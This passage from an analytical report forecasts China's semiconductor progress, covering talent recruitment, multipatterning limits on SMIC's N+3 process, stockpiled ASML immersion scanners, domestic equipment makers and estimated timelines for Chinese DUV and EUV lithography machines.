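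SMIC seems to have gained more from hiring Liang Mong Song, who joined as co-chief executive in 2017 after working at TSMC and Samsung. The AI Futures Project credits him and the engineers he brought with making SMIC a global player. The dates are consistent with this, since SMIC began volume production at 14 nm about two years after he arrived, and his team had finished developing 7 nm by the end of 2020. People who have solved a problem before can tell a company which approaches will fail, so it doesn't spend time trying them.

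SMIC also had state money, imported machines and a large engineering team, so Liang can't take all the credit. His arrival didn't reduce SMIC's lag, though the lag might well have grown without him. His experience didn't bring good yields quickly either. Three years after his team finished developing 7 nm, most of the dies for Huawei's phone chips were reportedly still failing. Experienced people shortened development, but SMIC still had to run its own wafers to find the defects in its process.

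Hiring is also harder to block than copying, because a court can order a company to return documents but not what an engineer has learned. ASML has faced both problems. The AI Futures Project says that Chinese hackers have broken into the company several times and that a former employee took secrets to China. ASML said the employee's theft was probably not "material to its business". That is plausible, since files on their own give a rival rather little, though ASML also had good reason to reassure its investors. Privacy laws limit how far ASML can track former employees, and it struggles to enforce its contracts with those who move to China. Former ASML staff have since been important to China's EUV prototype.

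### How much weight to put on skilled people

CSET surveyed seven semiconductor experts in 2021 about what was holding back Chinese makers of chip equipment. According to the AI Futures Project, the experts rated "talent with technical know-how" as the most important input, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to foreign machines for inspection combined.

This fits the historical cases, but the survey had only seven respondents. It also predates the broad controls of October 2022, which made foreign equipment much scarcer, and it covered making tools, not running a factory. The AI Futures Project criticises the survey's forecasting question for asking when China would have an "internationally competitive" lithography industry without tying this to a particular machine or output. The ranking of inputs doesn't depend on that wording, but it is better read as informed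 opinion that skilled people matter a great deal than as a set of weights for a model.

CSET also estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few of them returned, but those who did brought valuable experience and often got senior jobs. If 5% returned, those 55 people would be a tiny number compared with SMIC's workforce, but they could be enough to put several experienced engineers on each of the hardest problems. Barring such people from sensitive work abroad could backfire by encouraging them to go home, and CSET recommended using such restrictions more sparingly.

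### Whether AI can replace experience

Chinese firms can get help from AI, which ASML and TSMC lacked when they developed their current technology. At an industry forum in March 2026, Chinese executives named retaining talent as a constraint and AI in manufacturing as one way to narrow the gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders say AI demand is straining equipment* (2026). How much AI helps depends on the kind of work.

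The first gains should come in software. An EUV machine relies on millions of lines of code, and chipmakers need more to measure wafers and to do computational lithography, which calculates how to distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly. Coding agents can already do much of this work and test most of it without using a wafer. But software is only a small part of what a rival lacks.

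Simulation can save more time, because each experiment that engineers run on a computer may replace one in the factory. But a simulation has to reflect the actual machine. If nobody has noticed that a cooling hose matters, the hose won't be in the model. Engineers must therefore calibrate simulations against measurements from their own production line, and a company with little experience of a process has few such measurements.

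AI may replace some of the tacit knowledge that engineers use to analyze production data. A system that searches every machine's records might trace a pattern of failures to one pump far sooner than an inexperienced engineer would, but only if a sensor has recorded some sign of the problem. AI can also explain published research to a newcomer, but a model trained on public text lacks most of what TSMC's engineers know and have never written down.

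Physical trials are the slowest part. Suppose that bringing a process to a good yield takes 12 rounds of experiments, one after another. In each round, the wafers take three months to process, and engineers spend another month analysing them and planning the next round. The work takes 48 months. If AI made the analysis and planning instantaneous, it would take 36. If better simulation also removed a third of the rounds, it would take 24.

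Real factories run many experiments side by side and can test some changes on just a few steps, so these numbers are only a guide to where the savings come from. Faster analysis matters less when processing is slow. If each round took eight months in the factory, which is JP Morgan's estimate for a finished Ascend processor, instant analysis would save only a ninth of the total time, while cutting the number of rounds would still save a third.

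The AI Futures Project expects physical experiments to remain a bottleneck for much of this research, though more powerful AI could improve simulations, run automated laboratories and learn more from each experiment. It treats the size of this effect as a large source of uncertainty. A forecaster can reasonably shorten an estimate for a fixed milestone, such as good yields at 5 nm, if the reduction is based on fewer or faster trials rather than a general belief that AI speeds everything up. The same reduction shouldn't apply to parity with the frontier, because TSMC can use AI too and has far more production data.

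## Working out what restricted equipment does to a production line

However good its engineers become, SMIC has to work with the machines it can get. In lithography, the most important limit comes from physics. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a single exposure is

w = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k depends on the mask, the light-sensitive coating and the angle of the light, and it can't fall below 0.25 for a pattern of repeating lines. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, so it can never print repeating lines narrower than about 36 nm. In practice the limit is 38 nm, the figure that Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* gives for ASML's best immersion machines. Each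 line needs a gap of about the same width beside it, so the lines can repeat every 76 nm at the closest. Engineers call this distance the pitch. An EUV machine usually has an aperture of only 0.33, but its wavelength is so short that it can print lines at a pitch of about 26 nm.

Without EUV, a chipmaker needs multipatterning to achieve a pitch below 76 nm. Double patterning halves the minimum pitch to 38 nm, and quadruple patterning halves it again to 19 nm.

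The most direct way to double a pattern is to print every second line, etch it, and then print the remaining lines in between. If the second exposure is slightly out of place, the gaps alternate between too narrow and too wide. The sidewall method that SMIC appears to use avoids this problem because the spacing depends on the printed lines and the thickness of their coating, not on lining up a second exposure. But the walls form closed loops around the original lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into separate wires. A misplaced cut can sever the wrong wire or leave two wires joined. In quadruple patterning, any error in the first set of walls carries over to the set built on them.

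### What the N+3 teardown measured

SMIC's N+3 process, used to make Huawei's Kirin 9030, shows how these limits apply in practice. The table compares the pitches Ahmad and Wagner measured in that chip with those of a cheap phone chip TSMC made on N6. They infer that SMIC used quadruple patterning for the fins and the lowest wires, and double patterning for the next two wiring layers. The patterning methods for the gates and the fourth wiring layer follow from the 76 nm and 38 nm limits.

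| Layer | N+3 pitch | N6 pitch | Likely method on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple |
| Gates | 57 nm | 57 nm | Double |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm | Quadruple |
| Second layer (M1) | 38 nm | 57 nm | Double |
| Third layer (M2) | 40 nm | 40 nm | Double |
| Fourth layer (M3) | 44 nm | 40 nm | Double |

N6's fins are also too close together for double patterning, so the main difference between the two processes is in the wiring. SMIC fits five of its lowest wires between the power lines of each cell (the basic building block of a chip's layout), while TSMC fits four. SMIC also places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, whereas TSMC puts it to one side. Together these choices make SMIC's cells 228 nm tall, compared with 240 nm for TSMC's. Since the gates have the same pitch, the shorter cells account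 for all of N+3's 5% density advantage (113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million).

SMIC therefore accepts the extra difficulty of quadruple patterning in its wiring for a small gain over a process that TSMC introduced years earlier, and that difficulty is visible in the chip. Ahmad and Wagner found that the lowest wires vary in width from 21.5 to 24 nm, which they associate with quadruple patterning, and that these wires narrow more towards the bottom than those above. They also found that two of the three types of processor core could not hold their rated top speed, which suggests a problem with heat, power or stability. They measured only a few slices of the chip, so the comparison with N6 is more reliable than the exact dimensions.

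These measurements fit TechInsights' finding that N+3 falls short of commercial 5 nm. By Ahmad and Wagner's figures, N+3 has about 18% fewer transistors per square millimetre than their hypothetical N+4. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also reconstructs the complete set of masks. The number of masks would help a forecaster estimate SMIC's costs, but TechInsights sells its detailed results to subscribers.

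The two firms seem to disagree about where the improvement over N+2 came from. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights saw little improvement in the spacing of the fins and gates. Ahmad and Wagner found that the gate pitch and the cell height each shrank by 9.5%, which would make a circuit 18% smaller. Their figures better match the 22% shrinkage of a processor core whose design barely changed. If only the cell height had shrunk, more than half of that reduction would have had to come from a better layout.

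Neither teardown can show SMIC's yield, because both firms examined chips from phones on sale, and those chips had already passed Huawei's tests. A factory that throws away 80% of its dies and one that throws away 20% could sell identical chips. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, the TechInsights analyst quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expects "significant yield challenges" because SMIC's wires are so close together. His inference is reasonable, but he did not measure yield.

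The 38 nm limit would also make the next step harder. Ahmad and Wagner think that to match TSMC's 5 nm density with N+4, SMIC would have to shrink M2 to about 35 nm and probably M1 to 36 nm. Both layers would then need quadruple patterning. SMIC could avoid this for M1 by relaxing it to 54 nm, but that would leave fewer ways to route wires within each cell.

### What the extra passes cost

Multipatterning takes up machine time. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and that a factory using immersion DUV must double or quadruple the exposures on about a dozen layers. It estimates that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

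That estimate is plausible only for immersion machines. Adding 12–36 exposures to 80 raises the total by 15–45%, but factories print coarser layers on cheaper machines. If 40 of the 80 exposures needed an immersion machine, the additions would raise that number to 52–76, or 1.3 to 1.9 times as many. Even this may be too high for N+3, because the sidewall method multiplies the lines without exposing them again and needs extra exposures only for the cuts. Much of the added work falls on the machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure.

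Multipatterning also keeps the wafer in the factory longer. If it adds 30 masks, and each adds a day and a half of processing and waiting, the wafer would take 45 more days. By JP Morgan's estimates, an Ascend processor takes five months longer than similar TSMC chips to go from wafer start to finished package, so multipatterning could explain almost a third of the difference. The rest would have to come from packaging, queues and rework.

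Alignment is a more serious problem than speed. ASML's immersion machines all have about the same resolution, but they differ in overlay, the error in placing one layer on top of another. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives an overlay of 2.5 nm for machines that process 330 wafers an hour. That is the top speed of the NXT:1980 series, which Chinese firms mostly buy. The newer NXT:2100i, which the Dutch government restricts, has an overlay of about 1.3 nm between machines.

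In N+3's lowest layer, the gaps between wires are only about 10 nm wide. If a factory aligns two masks to the same earlier layer, each with an independent error of up to 2.5 nm, the two patterns can be misaligned by about 3.5 nm, a third of the gap. With the restricted machine, the misalignment would be about 1.8 nm. A connection that lands partly in the gap may leak current into the next wire or short-circuit it. Under the restriction on newer immersion machines, SMIC can therefore still print the same patterns, but probably with a lower yield.

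Huawei's smaller accelerator dies recover little of the yield lost to misalignment, which tends to spoil whole regions of a wafer regardless of die size.

Low yield can easily add more to the cost of a chip than the extra processing does. If multipatterning makes a wafer 50% more expensive but yield stays the same, each working die costs 50% more. If it also cuts the yield from 60% to 30%, each working die costs three times as much.

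High costs may not stop China from using multipatterning widely. A report from CNAS, another Washington think tank, concludes that the technique lowers yields, slows production and uses more energy, but could still supply enough chips to narrow China's gap with the United States in computing power. According to TrendForce's summary, the report argues that energy is a minor obstacle because China is adding generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. Whether China could make enough wafers this way depends partly on how many machines it has.

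### How many machines China has

Published counts differ mainly because they cover different equipment. DUV includes older machines that use 248 nm light, or 193 nm light without water, and these can't print the tightest layers of an advanced chip. The most useful recent count comes from a September 2026 study by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports the study's total and the number of ASML machines that can make 7 nm chips. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by an anonymous engineer with 30 years' experience in lithography, gives a similar total and values the machines at more than $25 billion.

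| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 374 | DUV machines of all kinds that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 | American Enterprise Institute |
| 129 | Immersion machines among those 374 | American Enterprise Institute |
| About 90 | Immersion machines that went to China in 2024 | American Enterprise Institute |
| 343 | Immersion machines in China | Shilov |
| 270 | ASML machines in China that can make 7 nm chips | Shilov |
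| About 350 | Immersion machines operating in China | @lithos_graphein |

These figures fit together reasonably well. The American Enterprise Institute estimated the 90 machines by applying China's 70% share of ASML's immersion sales to the 129 shipped. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) reports that the September study also puts China's purchases at up to 90 a year. At that rate, China would have needed almost four years to acquire its stock. But the figure of about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024 is probably a partial count, because it is too low for machines of all kinds over four years if 90 immersion machines arrived in 2024 alone.

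By a rough calculation, SMIC would need only a fraction of the 270 suitable machines to make its advanced wafers. A machine that processed 275 wafers an hour without ever stopping would make 2.4 million exposures a year. At half that rate, and with 60 immersion exposures per advanced wafer, SMIC would need 27 machines for its estimated capacity of 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, and 36 for the 60,000 expected for 2026. At a quarter of the theoretical maximum, it would need 72 machines for the larger figure, about a quarter of the total.

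On the same assumptions, the 90 machines that China bought in 2024 could process 150,000 advanced wafers a month. The number of scanners is therefore unlikely to be limiting SMIC's output of 7 nm chips today. Gerke likewise reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that the stockpile should cover several years of expansion.

Many of these machines are already making memory or older logic chips. Diverting them to advanced chips would be technically possible but would reduce that output. As Ball (2025) told Congress, the same immersion machines can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, and the Netherlands still allows some Chinese firms to buy the NXT:1980i for older products. Ahmad and Wagner add that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction. That would let Hua Hong's machines contribute too, although its engineers would first have to learn the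 processes.

The stock would run down faster at smaller nodes. If N+4 needed 90 immersion exposures per wafer instead of 60, the same machines would process a third fewer wafers. China also has fewer chances to add to the stock. Tom's Hardware reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026.

### Running the machines without ASML

A stockpiled machine is useful only while it stays accurate. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it at the factory. Parts also wear out, including some in the laser. Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, supplies the light sources, so replacement parts for them may fall under American export rules even though the machine is Dutch.

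Fitting a new part is often easier than getting the machine to work accurately again. An immersion machine has two stages that move wafers rapidly beneath the lens, with errors of less than a nanometre. Its sensors, optics and motors constantly correct one another, so engineers have to calibrate them together. Asia Times explains that removing a stage can contaminate the machine or destroy the calibration reference points, and that restoring those points takes software keys from the manufacturer. A Chinese factory could therefore have the right spare part and still be unable to use it.

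ASML may still do basic maintenance in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, current rules stop it from making upgrades that improve a machine's performance by more than a narrow margin. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that American officials were asking the Dutch government to end servicing for sensitive machines that China had already bought. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, played down the effect of the rules in force at the time. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, he says that a limited number of machines could not receive American parts, but that ASML could service the rest. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, could end that servicing.

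Industry observers disagree about whether ending servicing would reduce China's capacity. The American Enterprise Institute thinks it would, and expects China's machines to keep running indefinitely if servicing continues. @lithos_graphein argues that a ban would have the opposite effect in the long run, because Chinese toolmakers would take over the maintenance and be free to take the machines apart. They would also get access to the machines' operating data. Even the factories that own the machines can't see this data, which ASML uses to develop better models.

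Both sides could be right about different periods. If ASML's knowledge is as valuable as @lithos_graphein says, Chinese engineers will lack much of it when they first take over, and output could fall for months or years while they learn. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories already keep older ASML machines running with third-party engineers and parts bought outside official channels. But older machines making older chips can tolerate errors that would ruin an N+3 wafer.

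The size of the stock gives SMIC some protection. Suppose the government gave advanced logic production first claim on all 270 suitable machines, and SMIC needed 36. SMIC would still have enough after nine years if a fifth of the remaining machines went out of service each year, but it would fall short within three years if half did. Engineers could extend these times by stripping broken machines for parts. But China's older factories and its memory makers, including HBM suppliers, would lose most of their machines in the process.

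No one has published a failure rate for immersion machines running without ASML's support, so any forecast of how long they would last is largely a guess. Many machines might fail together, for instance if they needed the same software key after a routine repair. They could also become too inaccurate for N+3 long before they stopped working. A forecaster should therefore watch for rising alignment errors and falling yields, because the number of machines still running could be misleading.

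### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese toolmakers have done much better outside lithography. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, from 2019, called lithography the primary choke point for China and ranked deposition, etching and process control (the inspection and measurement of wafers) as secondary. American and Japanese firms dominated all three at the time. In 2025 Chinese suppliers accounted for 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share varied widely by type of equipment:

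| Equipment | Chinese share of purchases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | More than 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Naura, which makes both etching and deposition machines, is the clearest success. It took in 27 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020, and became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. AMEC, known mainly for etching, increased its revenue by more than 30% in 2025. ACM Research, which specialises in wafer cleaning, had sales of $901 million. SiCarrier, a newer company with links to Huawei, introduced about 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade show in March 2025, though machines at a trade show are at best working samples.

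These shares overstate how far China has replaced imports on its most advanced lines. They cover purchases for every kind of chip, and a new supplier usually finds it easier to sell machines for older processes, which tolerate larger errors. They also cover only one year's purchases, and most of the equipment in Chinese factories dates from when domestic firms sold much less. 3DTested says SMIC developed N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and "some domestic tools". Since the end of 2025 the government has required factories to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, so the domestic share will rise even if the machines don't improve.

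Some of the industry's leaders describe it as weaker than its sales figures suggest. In March 2026 one of SMIC's founders and the heads of Naura, YMTC (a memory maker) and Empyrean (a design-software firm) called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were calling for the government to consolidate it, so they had reason to emphasise its problems.

Multipatterning makes China's strengths and weaknesses in equipment matter more. Each extra round of sidewalls requires more deposition and etching, where Chinese suppliers are strongest, so SMIC may be able to obtain much of the equipment at home. But each round needs more measurement too, because engineers have to find a misplaced cut or an uneven wall before they build layers on top of it. Chinese firms are weaker here, and the Netherlands extended its export controls to some measurement and inspection equipment in September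 2024. A shortage of these machines would make defects harder to trace and slow the improvement in yield, though it may not reduce the number of wafers SMIC starts.

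## Forecasting when the rival can build its own lithography machines

SMIC has enough imported immersion machines to keep expanding for several years, but China will eventually need its own. The two most important dates to forecast are when Chinese immersion DUV machines can print 7 nm chips at commercial scale and when Chinese EUV machines can do the same at 5 nm. Export controls on lithography will no longer limit how many 7 nm chips China makes once it reaches the first milestone. The second would let SMIC move to denser chips without adding ever more multipatterning.

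### China's immersion machines

In 2002, the Chinese government gave the newly founded SMEE the job of building a 193 nm lithography machine without immersion. SMEE fell well short, and the state launched a new programme in 2008. According to the AI Futures Project, SMEE earned about $50 million in the early 2010s from a simpler 248 nm machine, then dropped it for lack of interest. It built a prototype 193 nm machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold hardly any. Its only steady sales have been of older ultraviolet machines, mostly for packaging. In 2025 it moved that business into a new company, AMIES.

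SMEE may also have prototype machines for 28 nm chips, but the evidence is mostly rumour. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had developed one, but the post soon disappeared. Two years later China's science ministry announced a contract for an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number. This was probably another 248 nm model, though people took it to be the 28 nm machine.

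Yuliangsheng has moved faster, although it seems to have been founded only in 2022. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine since September 2025. Tom's Hardware compares the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which ASML designed around 2008 for 32 nm-class chips. When the tests became public, it was unclear whether SMIC was making real chips with the machine or just checking that it could print a pattern. The goal was to have such machines on production lines from 2027.

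Aishengna, which combines teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, plans to build about five immersion lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported the news in July 2026 but did not name the company. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Reuters) reports that Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES reported within days that the first five machines had arrived, while other outlets expected deliveries later in the year.

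The Chinese machines still use some critical parts from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back output, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. If ASML sells all it can make, Aishengna's 20 machines would be equal to about an eighth of ASML's 2027 output.

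### The EUV prototype and its light source

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 25 microns wide, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and most other materials absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off special mirrors to reach the wafer.

China's prototype EUV lithography machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Asia Times's summary of a December 2025 Reuters investigation, a team including former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025, and it takes up nearly a whole factory floor. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The team used parts salvaged from older ASML machines and second-hand parts bought through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, and earn bonuses for success. The government wants the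 machine to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The light source is one of the hardest components to build, because a dim source takes longer to expose each wafer. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a two-year-old Shanghai start-up, exhibited a prototype. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as its main engineering problems. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) gives figures for comparing it with ASML's source. Langdao lists an output above 15 watts and continuous operation for more than 100 hours. ASML's source had reached 250 watts by 2018, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour, and in 2025 ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts.

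If speed rises in proportion to power, a machine with a 15-watt source would expose 7 or 8 wafers an hour. Running nonstop, it would make about 66,000 exposures a year, enough for 4,400 wafers if each needed 15 EUV exposures. SMIC's advanced lines start roughly that many wafers in three days. Actual output may be even lower, because Langdao doesn't state where it measured the power, and a reading taken close to the plasma would include light that never enters the scanner.

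Other Chinese groups report better results. A team in Harbin has reportedly reached about 100 watts by passing an electric current through the vaporised tin, but some analysts think this method is hard to scale up and better suited to inspecting masks. Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, leads a team that converted 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5%. Nobody has publicly shown any of these sources working inside a complete scanner. Langdao's staff expect mass production of the source alone to take three to five years.

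### A forecast based on ASML's history

ASML's progress took decades. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988. ASML shipped its first 248 nm machine in 1991, its first 193 nm machine in 1998 and its first immersion machine in 2004, followed by the NXT:1950i in 2009. In 2015 it introduced the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips and has been bought in large numbers by China. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018.

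EUV took almost as long. Commercial development began with an industry consortium in 1997, and ASML joined two years later. It shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and its first high-volume model in 2017. Samsung and TSMC put that model into commercial use in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5 nm chips in 2020. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes the effort as a 30-year race.

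In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, working with the publication The Substrate, used these dates to forecast China's progress. It made two estimates for each of two milestones: large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, and large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or better.

The industry method measures how long the global industry took from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, then adds that time to the year China started. The product method starts from the ASML machine that most resembles China's best current one, measures how long ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to the milestone, and adds that time to 2025. The forecasters chose two sets of dates for each calculation because the right start and end points are debatable.

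| Machine | Method | Time taken outside China | Starting point in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV | Industry | 30 years, from Nikon's research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV | Industry | 27 years, from ASML's first 248 nm machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
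| 7 nm DUV | Product | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 years, from the consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 years, from the consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | Huawei's move into chip equipment, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 12 years, from a 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
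| 5 nm EUV | Product | 14 years, from a 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Both methods give a midpoint of about 2035 for DUV, while for EUV one gives about 2041 and the other about 2038. The AI Futures Project matched the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines instead of its full 2010 prototype because the Chinese machine relies mainly on foreign parts.

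The product method in effect assumes that China's lag stays constant. If Yuliangsheng's 2025 machine is equivalent to ASML's 2007 machine, China is 18 years behind, and adding 18 years to 2015 and 2018 gives the table's dates of 2033 and 2036. For EUV, the assumed lag is 17 to 19 years. Anyone who disagrees with the forecast would therefore have to place China's current machines elsewhere on ASML's timeline or explain why the lag will change.

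So far China has moved at about ASML's pace. ASML took 13 years to get from its first 248 nm machine to its first immersion machine. China took about 14, counting from SMEE's 248 nm machine in 2011 to Yuliangsheng's prototype, though different companies built the two machines.

The ranges in the table come only from choosing different dates, so they don't show how likely China is to arrive earlier or later. The close agreement between the two DUV midpoints is weak support for the estimates, since both methods rely on the same history and mostly the same finishing date. The industry method's starting points are also hard to compare, because ASML began as an offshoot of Philips and inherited years of research, while SMEE started almost from nothing.

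ASML's history is probably a better guide to EUV than to DUV. The industry went through several earlier nodes before TSMC started making 7 nm chips in 2018, and chipmakers had little use for a 7 nm immersion machine until they reached that node. An adequate machine was possible earlier. Tom's Hardware notes that the NXT:1950i could in theory make 7 nm chips. Some of the 8 to 11 years therefore reflects the industry's schedule rather than the difficulty of improving the machine, so China might need less time. By contrast, chipmakers wanted EUV machines long before ASML could make them work well enough, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC even invested in ASML to keep the work going.

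A forecast that uses only ASML's dates is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out the possibility that China will never make a commercial EUV machine. Nikon and Canon both tried to develop EUV machines and never made a commercial one.

### Reasons to expect an earlier or later date

The AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point, but it doesn't publish an adjusted forecast. Its clearest reason for an earlier date is that China already knows which approach works. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV source before switching to tin, while the teams in Harbin and under Lin Nan both use tin. Decades of published research cover the basic approach, and former ASML staff can supply some of the know-how that the papers omit.

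Chinese engineers can also learn from foreign parts. They can take apart imported DUV machines and use second-hand components from intermediaries in prototypes while Chinese suppliers develop their own. But this is a poor way to supply a production line, because a manufacturer needs identical parts for every machine. ASML forbids its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that is partly owned by ASML and works only for it.

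Money is unlikely to be a constraint. The latest phase of China's national chip fund has $48 billion, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. ASML's suppliers had to judge whether EUV would ever be profitable, while Chinese suppliers can count on state support and a large market. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, compared with tens a year when ASML first sold EUV machines.

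China might also find a different way to make EUV light. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate it with a particle accelerator, but Tom's Hardware reports that this would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around and remains an academic project. There is little reason to change the forecast until it reaches at least the prototype stage.

The strongest reason for a later date is the weakness of Chinese suppliers. Before EUV, Zeiss already led the world in optics and Trumpf in industrial lasers. Many of China's suppliers instead grew out of university research. A machine also needs a suitable photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts Chinese companies' share of the immersion photoresist market below 1%, and these companies have barely begun research on a version for EUV.

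A delay in one critical subsystem can delay the whole machine. Suppose a machine needs five difficult subsystems, and each has a 70% chance of being ready by a certain year. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five will be ready by then is only 17%. Good news about light sources should therefore change a forecast for the whole machine much less than it changes a forecast for the light source.

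Chinese toolmakers have also lacked willing customers. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had tested the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to switch one on in its factory. Chinese chipmakers that do cooperate may still be less helpful than TSMC was to ASML, because they have less experience at the leading edge and can't buy all the other equipment needed to test an EUV machine at 5 nm.

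TrendForce reports that the Chinese industry leaders who want the government to consolidate the equipment industry also argue that creating "China's ASML" would take a coordinated national effort to pool money and people. Aishengna looks like a step toward that for DUV.

To have its own immersion machines in large-scale 7 nm production as early as 2030, China would need to do in five years what took ASML and TSMC 8 to 11, or move about twice as fast. That is ambitious but conceivable, given how much of the original time was spent on other nodes. To have its own EUV machines in commercial 5 nm production by 2030, China would have to move about two and a half times as fast as ASML did, with weaker suppliers. SMIC's record is discouraging because it also followed a known path, with state money and experienced engineers from abroad, yet only roughly kept pace with TSMC.

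A date in the early 2030s for DUV therefore seems somewhat more likely than the forecast's midpoint of 2035. There is much less reason to change the forecast of the late 2030s for EUV.

### Whether domestic production in 2026 refutes the forecast

A month after the forecast appeared, the news about Aishengna seemed to contradict it. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, contrasted the forecast with reports that the first machines would ship that year, and said that analysts had dismissed China's ambitions. The headline misstates the forecast, whose middle estimate is the mid-2030s and whose earliest is 2032. James wrongly gives 2038, the latest date in the DUV range, as the completion date for China's first viable 7 nm-capable scanner. The forecast is for large-scale production, so the first capable scanner should come years earlier.

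Aishengna's deliveries are close to what the forecasters expected. They knew that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine and that its makers were aiming for mass production in 2027, and they expected the 2027 version to resemble the NXT:1950i. If Aishengna's machines have already reached that level, China reached ASML's 2009 position a year earlier than forecast. Starting the product method from 2026 instead of 2027 moves its estimate from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

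The news could matter despite the small number of machines. SMIC's estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025 would require only about 27 ASML machines, so 25 more would be a large addition. Even at half the speed of ASML's, 25 Chinese machines would add significant capacity if they could print 7 nm layers accurately.

The main uncertainty is whether the rival's own lithography machines can make 7 nm chips. Factories are validating them only for 28 nm, which needs a single exposure per layer and so tolerates larger alignment errors than 7 nm does. No one has published alignment errors for Aishengna's machine. Tom's Hardware says qualifying it for production could take many months, and its report on Chinese chip executives judged that going below 10 nm would require redesigned scanners and several more years.

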